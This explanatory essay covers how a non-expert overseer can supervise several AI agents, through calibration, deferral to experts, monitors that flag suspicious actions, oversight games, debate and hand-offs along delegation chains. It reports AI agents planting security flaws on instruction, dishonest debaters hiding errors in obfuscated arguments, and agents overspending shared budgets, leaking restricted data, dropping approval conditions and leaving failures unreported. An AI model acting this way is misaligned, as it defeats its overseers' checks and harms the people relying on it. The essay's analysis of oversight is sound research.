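Even a calibrated agent may not know which of its plans is wrong. If it is right 90 percent of the time and reports 90 percent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone choose what to check. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent on simulated household tasks and reduced the average gap between its confidence and its success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained agent could recognise which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. A tax agent like this could warn the baker that write-offs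 are difficult, but might not notice that it had misread the rule this time. She could at least tell it to look for errors in its own work, since Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration when they framed the self-assessment as a search for bugs.

In a different approach, called learning to defer, a system learns from past cases when to rely on its own prediction and when to pass a case to an expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system should consult an expert when the expected reduction in error is worth more than the fee. The system therefore has to learn both where it does badly and where the expert does well. In the escalation rule, this means learning about q and r as well as p.

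Montreuil and colleagues also have the system learn to correct the expert's answers. A forecaster who follows changes in temperature well but always guesses too high is still useful, because the system can subtract the bias. On four test data streams, this approach had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. An agent could allow for a baker who always underestimates how long building work will take. But the system in the study receives the true result after every prediction, which the baker's tax agent seldom does, and the baker will probably answer too few questions of any one kind for an agent to learn much about her errors.

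### False alarms

A separate detector can flag suspicious actions, so that stopping doesn't depend on the agent's own confidence. Because bad actions are rare, most of its alerts may be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are bad, and the detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It will raise about 58 alerts, of which 9 are real.

When an alert appears, there is then a 15 percent chance that something is wrong. With the figures from the tax example, the expert's answer to an alert is worth about $1,060 and the baker's is worth about $40. A few minutes of the baker's time would cost that much. Frequent alerts that are mostly false would also cause approval fatigue.

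Anthropic reduces false alarms by checking twice. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower check re-examines them. The filter alone wrongly flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. The two stages together flag only 0.4 percent of harmless actions but miss 17 percent of dangerous ones. If 10 of 1,000 actions are bad, the filter alone would raise about 93 alerts, 9 of them real, while both stages together would raise about 12, 8 of them real. If q and r stay the same, the baker's answer to one of those 12 is worth almost $1,900, because the flagged plan is now more likely wrong than right. A precise detector can thus make a lay person's answers worth having, though it also misses more errors. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

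Most alerts don't reach the user. When the checks block an action, the coding agent first looks for a safer way to do the job, and it stops to ask the user only after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. The baker could correct such a mistake, because she knows what she agreed to.

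### The Oversight Game

The escalation rule treats the overseer's behaviour as fixed, but she also has to decide when to pay attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both her decision and the agent's. At each step, the agent has a proposed action and chooses to "play", which carries it out, or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can correct or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees; otherwise it goes ahead.

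The model extends *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which a robot can act at once or let a human switch it off. The robot has an incentive to let the human do so if it is unsure what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that this incentive weakens if the robot is confident about what the human wants and knows that the human is irrational. This is a worry for a non-expert overseer, whose answers to technical questions may well look irrational to an agent.

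Overman and Bayati's main theorem is that if the agent benefits from acting alone instead of asking, the human is no worse off. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about her wishes. The proof rests on two assumptions. First, the situation is a potential game, meaning that whenever one player alone changes behaviour, a single shared quantity changes by exactly as much as that player's own result. If the agent gains by not asking, the shared quantity must have risen. Second, any part of the human's result outside this quantity must not fall when the agent stops asking. Her total result therefore can't fall. The second assumption might not hold if the baker valued the questions themselves, for example because they taught her something about tax.

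One way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The theorem then follows almost by definition, and building an agent that has this reward is the hard part. With a shared reward, Overman and Bayati also prove that if the two can cooperate safely, there is a safe arrangement with the least possible oversight. In that arrangement, neither side can reduce the small penalties further by changing its own behaviour unless it gives up safety.

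In the first experiment, the researchers added lava to a grid after an agent had learned a route across it. A simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. After both had learned when to involve the other, the agent reached the goal without entering lava, and each intervened on about 28 percent of steps. In a second experiment, language models played both parts in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones.

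Encouragingly, an overseer who didn't know the route could keep the agent safe. But that overseer could see the lava, and the baker can't recognize a dangerous clause in her lease. No people took part in either experiment. By design, the model lets the human intervene only when the agent asks, so it offers no protection against an agent that fails to notice a risk.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies an overseer who can't see the danger. In one example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf. The move is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and the robot's sensors show that it is damaged. The operator knows only that there is a 30 percent chance of damage, so she values the move at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 and would approve it if asked. Since asking carries a penalty and wouldn't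 change her decision, the robot goes ahead without asking, and the load probably falls.

The outcome changes if she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The question is then enough reason to stop the robot, even if she knows nothing about shelves. This works only if false alarms are uncommon. With these values, she should intervene if the chance of damage is above 34 percent. If only 15 percent of the robot's questions were about real hazards, she would be right to ignore them. Tong assumes that the robot's information is correct and that its goals match hers.

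### Adjusting an agent's caution after mistakes

If the baker doesn't know p, q or r, another approach is to choose an acceptable rate of bad actions and adjust the agent's caution until it meets that rate. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) does this with conformal decision theory, which uses observed losses to tune decisions without assuming how often risky situations will arise.

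The agent proposes several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing, and scores how useful each would be. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also scores them. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ is the level of caution. After each action it updates λ:

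new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a bad action and 0 otherwise. The target rate of bad actions is α, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ, the level of caution. If α is 5 percent and η is 0.3, a bad action raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen good actions cancel out one bad one, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 is bad, which is the target rate.

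After n actions, the method guarantees that the share of bad ones is at most

α + [(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1] / n,

where λ_safe is a level of caution at which the agent always chooses the fallback. If λ_safe is 3 and λ starts at 0, the second term is 11/n in this example. The limit is then 16 percent after 100 actions and about 6 percent after 1,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

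In a test on 300 real software problems, an AI agent wrote three solutions to each, and the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough ones. Ten weaker models reviewed the solutions, and the quickest attempt served as the fallback. With a target of choosing flawed solutions 5 percent of the time, the system chose them 5.0 percent of the time. But it lost most of the benefit of the more thorough work, solving only 14.3 percent of the problems, compared with 12.0 percent when it always used the fallback and 29.0 percent when it always used the thorough solution. In a text-based adventure game, by contrast, the agent earned about as much reward with a 15 percent target for ethical violations as it did without any restriction.

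The guarantee requires someone to observe the losses. Overman and Bayati show that a limited delay in observing them only slows the method down, but a tax audit may come years later or not at all. If the baker never finds out about an error, the system records a success and becomes less cautious. The fallback must also be harmless. Keeping the current insurance policy may be harmless, but doing nothing about a tax return due on Friday is not.

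The method is also poorly suited to rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because it controls only the average failure rate over many actions. The baker will sign very few leases, and a 5 percent rate of ruinous ones would not reassure her. She could use the method more sensibly for routine changes to product descriptions in her web shop, because there are many of them, she can recognise a bad one herself, and the agent can always leave the old text in place.

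## Theory of what a lay person can learn when agents disagree

The baker may never find out that her tax agent made a mistake, but she can see whether a second agent gives the same answer.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose she asks two agents a yes-or-no question, such as whether she may write off the whole oven this year. Each agent is wrong 10 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so they agree in 82 percent. The share of these agreements that are wrong is

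0.01 / 0.82 = 1.2 percent.

Now suppose that 8 of each agent's 10 points of error have a common cause, such as an outdated web page that both of them read. In 8 percent of cases they fail together. In the other 92 percent, each agent has 2 points of error left and makes them independently, at a rate of 2/92, or about 2.2 percent. Both are then wrong by coincidence in 0.92 × 0.022² = 0.04 percent of all cases, and both are right in 0.92 × 0.978² = 88.04 percent. The share of agreements that are wrong is

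0.0804 / (0.0804 + 0.8804) = 8.4 percent.

One agent alone is wrong 10 percent of the time, so she has learned almost nothing from the second opinion. Yet the agents now agree 96 percent of the time instead of 82, which looks more reassuring. She can't tell from the agreement rate whether her agents are accurate or just tend to make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the agents' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

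chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

When ρ is zero, the agents are wrong together only by coincidence. In the example of the outdated web page, ρ is about 0.78. If the agents have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, both are wrong in 0.5 percent of cases when their errors are independent, and in 5 percent when their errors overlap as much as possible.

When the agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, but the baker doesn't know which. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she is wrong on 10 percent of all questions, the same as if she had asked one agent. The second agent helps only if somebody can settle the dispute. The table assumes an accountant who settles disagreements correctly 95 percent of the time.

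| | Independent errors | 8 of 10 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| Agents agree | 82% | 96.1% |
| Wrong when they agree | 1.2% | 8.4% |
| Questions that go to the accountant | 18% | 3.9% |
| Errors left after the accountant's answers | 1.9% | 8.2% |

If the agents' errors are independent, she gets most of the benefit of an accountant while paying for fewer than one question in five. She pays for even fewer if the agents share errors, but then the accountant never sees most of the mistakes.

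### Why agents fail together

Correlated errors are mistakes that agents make together because they share a model, data or instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured them across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture or a similar size, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

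Brand names are a poor guide to whether two models will make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from a company named Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote didn't always select that answer. Confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors. In a small exploratory test of 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found models from two providers giving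 the same wrong answers with high confidence.

Adding a second agent from another model family may help the baker only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested such pairings on 15 models with downloadable weights, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing across families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly.

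The formula shows why the gain is small. If two agents are each wrong 10 percent of the time, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of their agreements that are wrong from 4.8 to 3.9 percent. Keeping the higher correlation but halving both error rates reduces it to 2.1 percent. She should therefore give accuracy more weight than model family when choosing the second agent. The models in these studies are weaker than the best of late 2026, but Kim and colleagues found more overlap in errors among more accurate models, so newer models are unlikely to be safer to treat as independent.

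Instructions are the shared cause she can do most about. If the orchestrator wrongly tells two excellent agents that the oven is electric, both will give the wrong insurance advice. She should have the second agent work from the original documents, without the first agent's summary or the orchestrator's.

### Creating overlap

Specialists in different fields rarely answer the same question, so her five agents have little to disagree about. She can give two agents the same task, but this costs twice as much, and they may disagree about tax law, which she can't judge.

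She can also check whether one agent has assumed something that falls within another agent's field. Suppose the tax agent calculates her first-year deductions on the assumption that the tables open on March 1, but the lease agent has a letter in which the landlord permits seating from May 1. The tax agent may have applied every tax rule correctly, but its figures depend on a date it had no reason to question. The baker can spot the conflict without knowing tax or lease law, and the letter shows which date is right.

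| Assumption | Agent that relies on it | Agent whose subject it is | What settles a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tables open on March 1 | Tax | Lease and employment | The landlord's letter |
| There are six employees | Insurance | Lease and employment | The payroll |
| The lemon cake contains no nuts | Web shop | Food safety | Her recipe |
| The shop may seat eight people | Food safety | Lease and employment | The plan attached to the lease |
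| The shop stores no card numbers | Insurance | Web shop | An inspection of the shop's database |

For this to work, every agent has to list its assumptions and the source of each. Five agents form ten pairs, so there may be dozens of entries to compare, but a program can check the dates and numbers and send her only the mismatches.

Seam checks can miss two kinds of mistakes. If the tax agent applies last year's limit on write-offs, no other agent has a reason to look up the limit, so the mistake doesn't appear in any comparison between agents. If the orchestrator gave two agents the same wrong date, their entries will match, so at least one side of each comparison should come from a document.

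She can get a third kind of overlap with little effort by asking the same agent opposite questions in separate sessions. An agent that accepts both "the lease allows a gas oven" and "the lease does not allow a gas oven" is wrong about one of them, whatever the lease provides. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to prove, without knowing any of the answers, that two models share errors. In their illustration, both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true statement, and the contradiction reveals the shared error. In the other 4, they reject the true statement, so their shared error looks the same as agreement on the right answer. The test gets weaker as agents become more consistent, because a consistent agent that misreads the lease will misread it the same way in both sessions.

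### Turning a disagreement into something she can settle

A disagreement between two experts is usually too large for a lay person to decide. The following procedure cuts it down:

1. Each agent answers alone, before it can see the other's answer. It lists the claims on which its answer depends and gives a source for each. Both answers stay on file unchanged, because agents that confer first may give up a correct dissent.
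2. A program or another agent lines up the two lists and marks every claim as shared, disputed or present in only one of them. A claim that one agent never mentions can matter as much as one that it denies.
3. The agents look for the point on which the rest turns. To test a candidate, the orchestrator asks each agent whether it would change its answer if that point went against it. If neither would, they haven't found the point yet.
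4. The orchestrator rewrites that point as a question that a test, a document or the baker can settle. If none of them can, the question goes to a human specialist.

Suppose the new oven needs an $8,000 ventilation duct. One lease agent concludes that the landlord must pay for it, and another concludes that the baker must. Their lists show that they agree on what the original lease requires and where the duct will run. But only one of them counted a later amendment as binding, and that amendment makes the tenant responsible for ventilation. Each agent would change its answer if it were wrong about whether the amendment is binding. The baker can look in her filing cabinet to see whether she and the landlord ever signed it.

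In a less favorable case, the agents might disagree about whether a duct counts as "structural" under her state's law. She would then need a lawyer, but the lawyer would answer one question instead of reviewing a forty-page lease, which should lower the bill.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a more automatic version of the third step. The decisive point, called the crux, may be a disputed premise, a reasoning step or a smaller question. In every round, each agent identifies the crux, updates its confidence, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when the agents agree or reach a limit. With AI models as the weaker judges, this method produced more accurate judgments than debate did.

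Their theory shows that if the agents usually reach agreement, the final accuracy depends mostly on the agents and hardly at all on the judge. A lay principal's ignorance of tax therefore does little harm, but she also does little to protect the outcome. The agents may agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and she couldn't tell this from a good resolution. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the agents follow instructions honestly. The sealed answers offer some protection because they show her that there was a dispute. If one agent changed its answer, she can ask which document persuaded it and read that document.

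### Debate

Debate relies on competition rather than cooperation. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI agents see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska, and the other proposes Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after three statements would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate should therefore continue until one agent has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind, even if she felt sure earlier.

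The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test by experiment. They also intended debate mainly for training, so that agents trained on many judged debates would answer honestly without one. The baker would instead use debate on finished agents to check a single answer, and if those agents have never trained for debate, she can't count on the opponent to find a lie.

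A judge may need to settle only the last disputed step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers, but the same method works for bookkeeping. Suppose an agent gives a baker a total for 4,096 receipts, and an opponent says the total is wrong. The first agent must then state a subtotal for each half of the receipts. The two subtotals must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, and the opponent says which. After 12 such halvings, a single receipt is left. The baker only has to check that each pair of subtotals adds up to the figure it was split from, and then read that one receipt.

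*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A reviewing agent claims that some code returns a wrong value. The agent that wrote the code traces the calculation, the reviewer disputes one step that uses outside software, and the writer cites the manual. The reviewer answers that the manual describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

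In theory, debate lets a weak judge decide very hard questions. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a computer program that can perform only calculations of manageable length. Given one agent's answer and supporting evidence, this program can decide questions in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found. With two agents debating perfectly, it can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that need a manageable amount of memory, even if solving them directly would take an astronomical time. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real agents don't debate perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

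What a lay principal can learn from a debate depends largely on where it ends. The debate over the receipts ends in a number the baker can read, but a dispute over her lease may end in two readings of a legal term, which are no easier for her to judge than the original question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests letting judges report low confidence when a debate has settled nothing, or having them accept an answer only if one side has positively proved it. The baker could likewise answer "I can't tell" and send the last question to her lawyer. Non-experts sometimes judge better after a debate, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

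### Obfuscated arguments

The opponent in the receipts example always knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found, in *Debate update*, that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that any given step has a small chance of being flawed. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can hardly tell the two situations apart.

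Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A standard test proves that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some value X and that it has none above X. One of these must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding the factors, which is extraordinarily hard. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, but they found arguments of the same kind for all the physics questions they studied.

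Their recipe for such an argument takes little skill. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, there is less than one chance in a thousand that ten independent claims of this kind are all true. The debater then has several plausible but false claims to reason from, without knowing which ones are false.

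A random sample of the steps in a long argument will usually miss a single false one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or if it would take many flaws to overturn it.

Expert advice may fit neither description. Barnes and Christiano note that experts are often right to be confident for reasons they can't spell out in steps a lay person could verify. A lawyer who has seen forty disputes over ventilation may know how this one would end, partly from a feel for such cases. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short in the system's own terms but too long to write out in steps a human can judge.

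### Replies to the objection

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes the need to find the flaw. One agent, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability to dispute and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden an error that neither agent can locate, the estimator can give every smaller claim a low probability, and the prover can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

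The estimator can also defeat a correct argument if slight shifts in the probabilities of its parts would change its conclusion. The prover therefore has to find a stable argument, and for some true claims it may be unable to find one efficiently. The method errs towards rejecting claims, which suits a baker deciding whether to sign a lease, but she may miss a deduction she is entitled to. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

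*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each individual question. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and an agent says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are false entries. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has at least a one-in-four chance of hitting a false entry. Eleven random picks would expose the lie with about 96 percent probability.

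If the agent says that only 50 of the 99 entries support the claim, one false entry among the 50 would overturn the result, and picking entries at random would seldom find it. The opponent may then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error, and the agent loses.

Checking takes more rounds when one argument depends on another. If deciding what one paper shows takes a similar argument of its own, the chance of catching a lie in each round falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16, and with a third layer to 1 in 64. To have a 95 percent chance of catching the lie, the judge would need 47 rounds for two layers and 191 for three. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking for it.

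This is awkward for legal and tax advice, which often has the form "the relief applies if all of these conditions hold". If one of 30 conditions is false, checking one at random has a 1-in-30 chance of finding it. If there are only seven conditions, the baker can have them all checked.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the amount of a debate the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits. In their method, cross-examination, one agent writes down every step of a calculation and the other points to a single step it says is wrong. The judge reads which step that is, looks up its inputs and result, and checks whether the result follows.

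A query here is one bit of the transcript, and most of the 20 bits give the location of the disputed step, so the number can't be converted into minutes of the baker's time. The proof also assumes agents of unlimited ability, so the opponent can always find the error. It shows how little a judge would have to read if obfuscation were not a problem, but not whether so little reading would still be enough when the agents have limits.

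### The lay person as a fallible verifier

All these replies assume that the human's final judgment is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person reviews one fixed claim by an AI system through a series of small checks. She rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Three quantities describe a check:

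- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI system gives her an adequate answer to check.

If these stay the same from one check to the next, then after n checks

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ [1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ.

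The first bound holds no matter how the AI system adapts its answers. It assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes whenever she makes a mistake on a check. Both bounds fall as n grows. More checks protect her against false claims, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues work through a case in which the claim is the result of multiplying two large tables of numbers. A quick test with random numbers catches a wrong result at least half the time, so q is 0.5. They set a at 0.99 and c at just over 0.99, and want to accept at most 5 percent of false claims and at least 90 percent of true ones. Five quick tests meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3 percent of false claims and at least 91.1 percent of true ones. Four would accept too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. Doing the whole multiplication once is an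 exact check, but they assume that slips are more likely. It accepts at least 93.8 percent of true claims, but its bound for false claims is 6.2 percent, which is above the 5 percent target.

The result depends heavily on the person's reliability. If she gets each quick test right only 90 percent of the time, she needs six of them to get below 5 percent, and the guarantee for true claims falls to about 50 percent. If she can't carry out a check at all, c is zero and she learns nothing from a pass, however many times she repeats the check. Smaller checks help a lay principal only if they are easy enough for her to get nearly all of them right.

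In another of their examples, an organiser reviews a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If one requirement fails, a random draw has a 1 in 100 chance of picking it. With c at 0.9, the organiser would need 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a faulty schedule down to 5 percent. Going through all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. The baker should likewise check every seam on her list, not just a sample, against records that the agents can't alter. She can also question the agents, but a plausible explanation doesn't count as a passed check.

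Nobody has measured c for real reviewers. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second AI model played the reviewer, but that model challenged arguments freely instead of carrying out prescribed checks. With one pair of models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the reviewer accepted 32 percent of wrong first answers unchanged and 25 percent of right ones. The theory also assumes the checks already exist, but somebody has to design them. For the oven, an accountant could do this once by listing the conditions for the write-off and the document that proves each one. The baker could then go through the list herself, comparing dates, amounts and signatures.

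## Theory of delegation through chains of agents

The baker can compare her agents' documents with an accountant's checklist, but the agents may have prepared those documents for a slightly different job from the one she gave, because most of them receive her instructions through other agents. A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from her to the orchestrator, then to the specialists and any helpers they start. Her instruction can change at each hand-off, and so can the answer on its way back to her.

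### One instruction, three hand-offs

Suppose she tells the orchestrator, "Keep the costs of the new shop down." She has $40,000 for the oven, the tables and everything that goes with them. She would gladly pay extra for fire insurance, but she doesn't mention this because it seems obvious.

The orchestrator asks the insurance agent to minimise the cost of cover. The insurance agent starts a helper, a temporary agent for a single task, and asks it for the lowest premium. The helper finds a policy that costs $900 a year less and probably covers gas ovens, judging by a broker's web page. The insurance agent reports that the policy covers gas ovens. It adds that the landlord's approval is a formality and can come later, although the lease requires his approval before any change of insurer. The orchestrator then tells the baker only that the new policy is ready and will save her $900 a year.

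Each agent more or less followed its instructions, but the helper never learned why she wanted to save money, so it couldn't know that she would have paid $900 to be sure of her cover. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. An AI model complies as long as a request breaks no firm rule, so in a long chain each agent may pass a small misunderstanding on to the next.

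The agents can together exceed her spending limit even if each stays within its own. If the orchestrator allows each of the five specialists $10,000, they can spend $50,000 in total. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which five service agents could each compensate the same customer. Each agent had its own approval limit, and the company had a cap on the total. The combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs.

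The messages still mentioned the landlord's approval, but no longer as a condition. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this kind of loss by giving AI models tasks in which a missing approval should have blocked an action. A reviewing agent had correctly identified the problem every time. When the hand-off left the problem for someone else to deal with, the condition stopped being binding in 76.7 percent of cases, and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 60.8 percent. When the hand-off repeated the original condition unchanged, no agent chose a forbidden action.

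The helper's "probably" also disappeared. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, agents passed on the results of a sales meeting through summaries and customer records. In 137 of 146 cases, the first summary misstated how certain something was. In one run, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18 percent discount, but the final email to the customer said that the company had approved it.

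Finally, the baker no longer knows that the claim about gas ovens came from a broker's web page. If the food-safety agent later reads the same page, the baker may think that two agents have confirmed the claim independently. Information about failures can also be lost. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an agent that couldn't open a World Bank page because the site blocked automated visitors. The agent didn't report this to the orchestrator, which kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

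### How much a chain loses

If each hand-off preserves an instruction with probability f, and the losses are independent, then

chance that the instruction survives k hand-offs = fᵏ.

If an instruction has a 95 percent chance of surviving each hand-off, it survives three hand-offs 86 percent of the time and five 77 percent of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to agents that each lose 3 percent, which gives a loss of 14.1 percent after five hand-offs and 26.3 percent after ten. Williamson (1967) made a similar argument about companies in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, arguing that each level carries out only a fraction of its manager's directions and that the accumulated loss limits how large a firm can grow.

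The figure of 77 percent for five hand-offs assumes that losses are independent, which is unrealistic, but it is close to the worst case. If no two losses ever coincide, the instruction survives all five hand-offs 75 percent of the time. If all the losses have one cause, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads either every agent or none, it survives 95 percent of the time.

But the formula also assumes that later steps never recover what earlier steps lose. In the sales simulation, later steps caught 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer. If the baker's chain recovered the same share, the loss over three hand-offs would fall from 14 percent to about 5 percent.

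A bigger problem is that no single value of f fits everything in a message. The first sales summary nearly always got the degree of certainty wrong, yet it stated the scope of the deal correctly in all 146 cases. Removing a later hand-off would help little if the first summary had already left out the doubt.

*Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* used questionnaires from 215 departments to compare control over how people work with control over what they produce. Control over results passed through three levels with relatively little loss, whereas control over behaviour showed almost no consistency between levels. If the same is true of AI agents, the baker should pass down a result that someone can test and say less about how to reach it.

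### What a sound hand-off carries

When the orchestrator gives the insurance job to the specialist, its message could contain the following:

- **The goal and its reason.** "Keep the costs of the new shop down," in her own words, because she wants to avoid borrowing. She will pay more to stay insured against fire.
- **The limits.** The agent may commit up to $3,000 a year and may not cancel or sign anything.
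- **A test for completion.** The job is finished when she has three written quotes that name the gas oven, cover at least $500,000 of damage and leave her no more than the first $1,000 of a claim.
- **Doubts and stop conditions.** The agent must pass these up in their original wording, with their sources, along with anything it tried and failed to do.
- **The authorisation.** A record shows who gave which permission, to which agent, and until when.

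The limits can only narrow on the way down. An agent that delegates part of its work may pass on only the permissions that part needs, which Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation. In the bakery, it might work like this:

| | Orchestrator | Insurance agent | Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $40,000 in total | $3,000 of it, for premiums | None |
| Information | All project files | Old policy, equipment list, payroll | Equipment list and number of staff |
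| Actions | Assign work and reserve money | Prepare an application | Request quotes |
| Expires | June 30 | March 1 | Tonight |

The helper may still misunderstand the job, but it can't spend her money or reveal anyone's wages. Narrowing permissions limits the damage from a bad hand-off but doesn't make one less likely. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes digital credentials that cryptographically prevent an agent from granting another agent more permissions than it has.

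Narrow individual limits don't protect a shared budget, as in the example of the five $10,000 allowances. The agents need a common account where they reserve money before spending it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that checks each transaction against both an individual and a total limit, sets the amount aside, and only then issues a single-use permission.

Limits on what a person may see also need to pass from agent to agent. Ma and colleagues had agents request personnel data through a specialist with more access than the person asking. Restricted data reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have checked what the requester was entitled to see, but it never did. When the researchers passed the requester's permissions along with the request, the leak occurred in none of 20 runs with one model.

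Expiry dates help because the baker may forget to withdraw a permission. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two times, and can also end the permission early. Early withdrawal is harder when permissions overlap. If the tax and insurance agents have both given one helper access to the payroll, withdrawing one permission may leave the other in force. The baker therefore needs a control that stops everything below a given agent.

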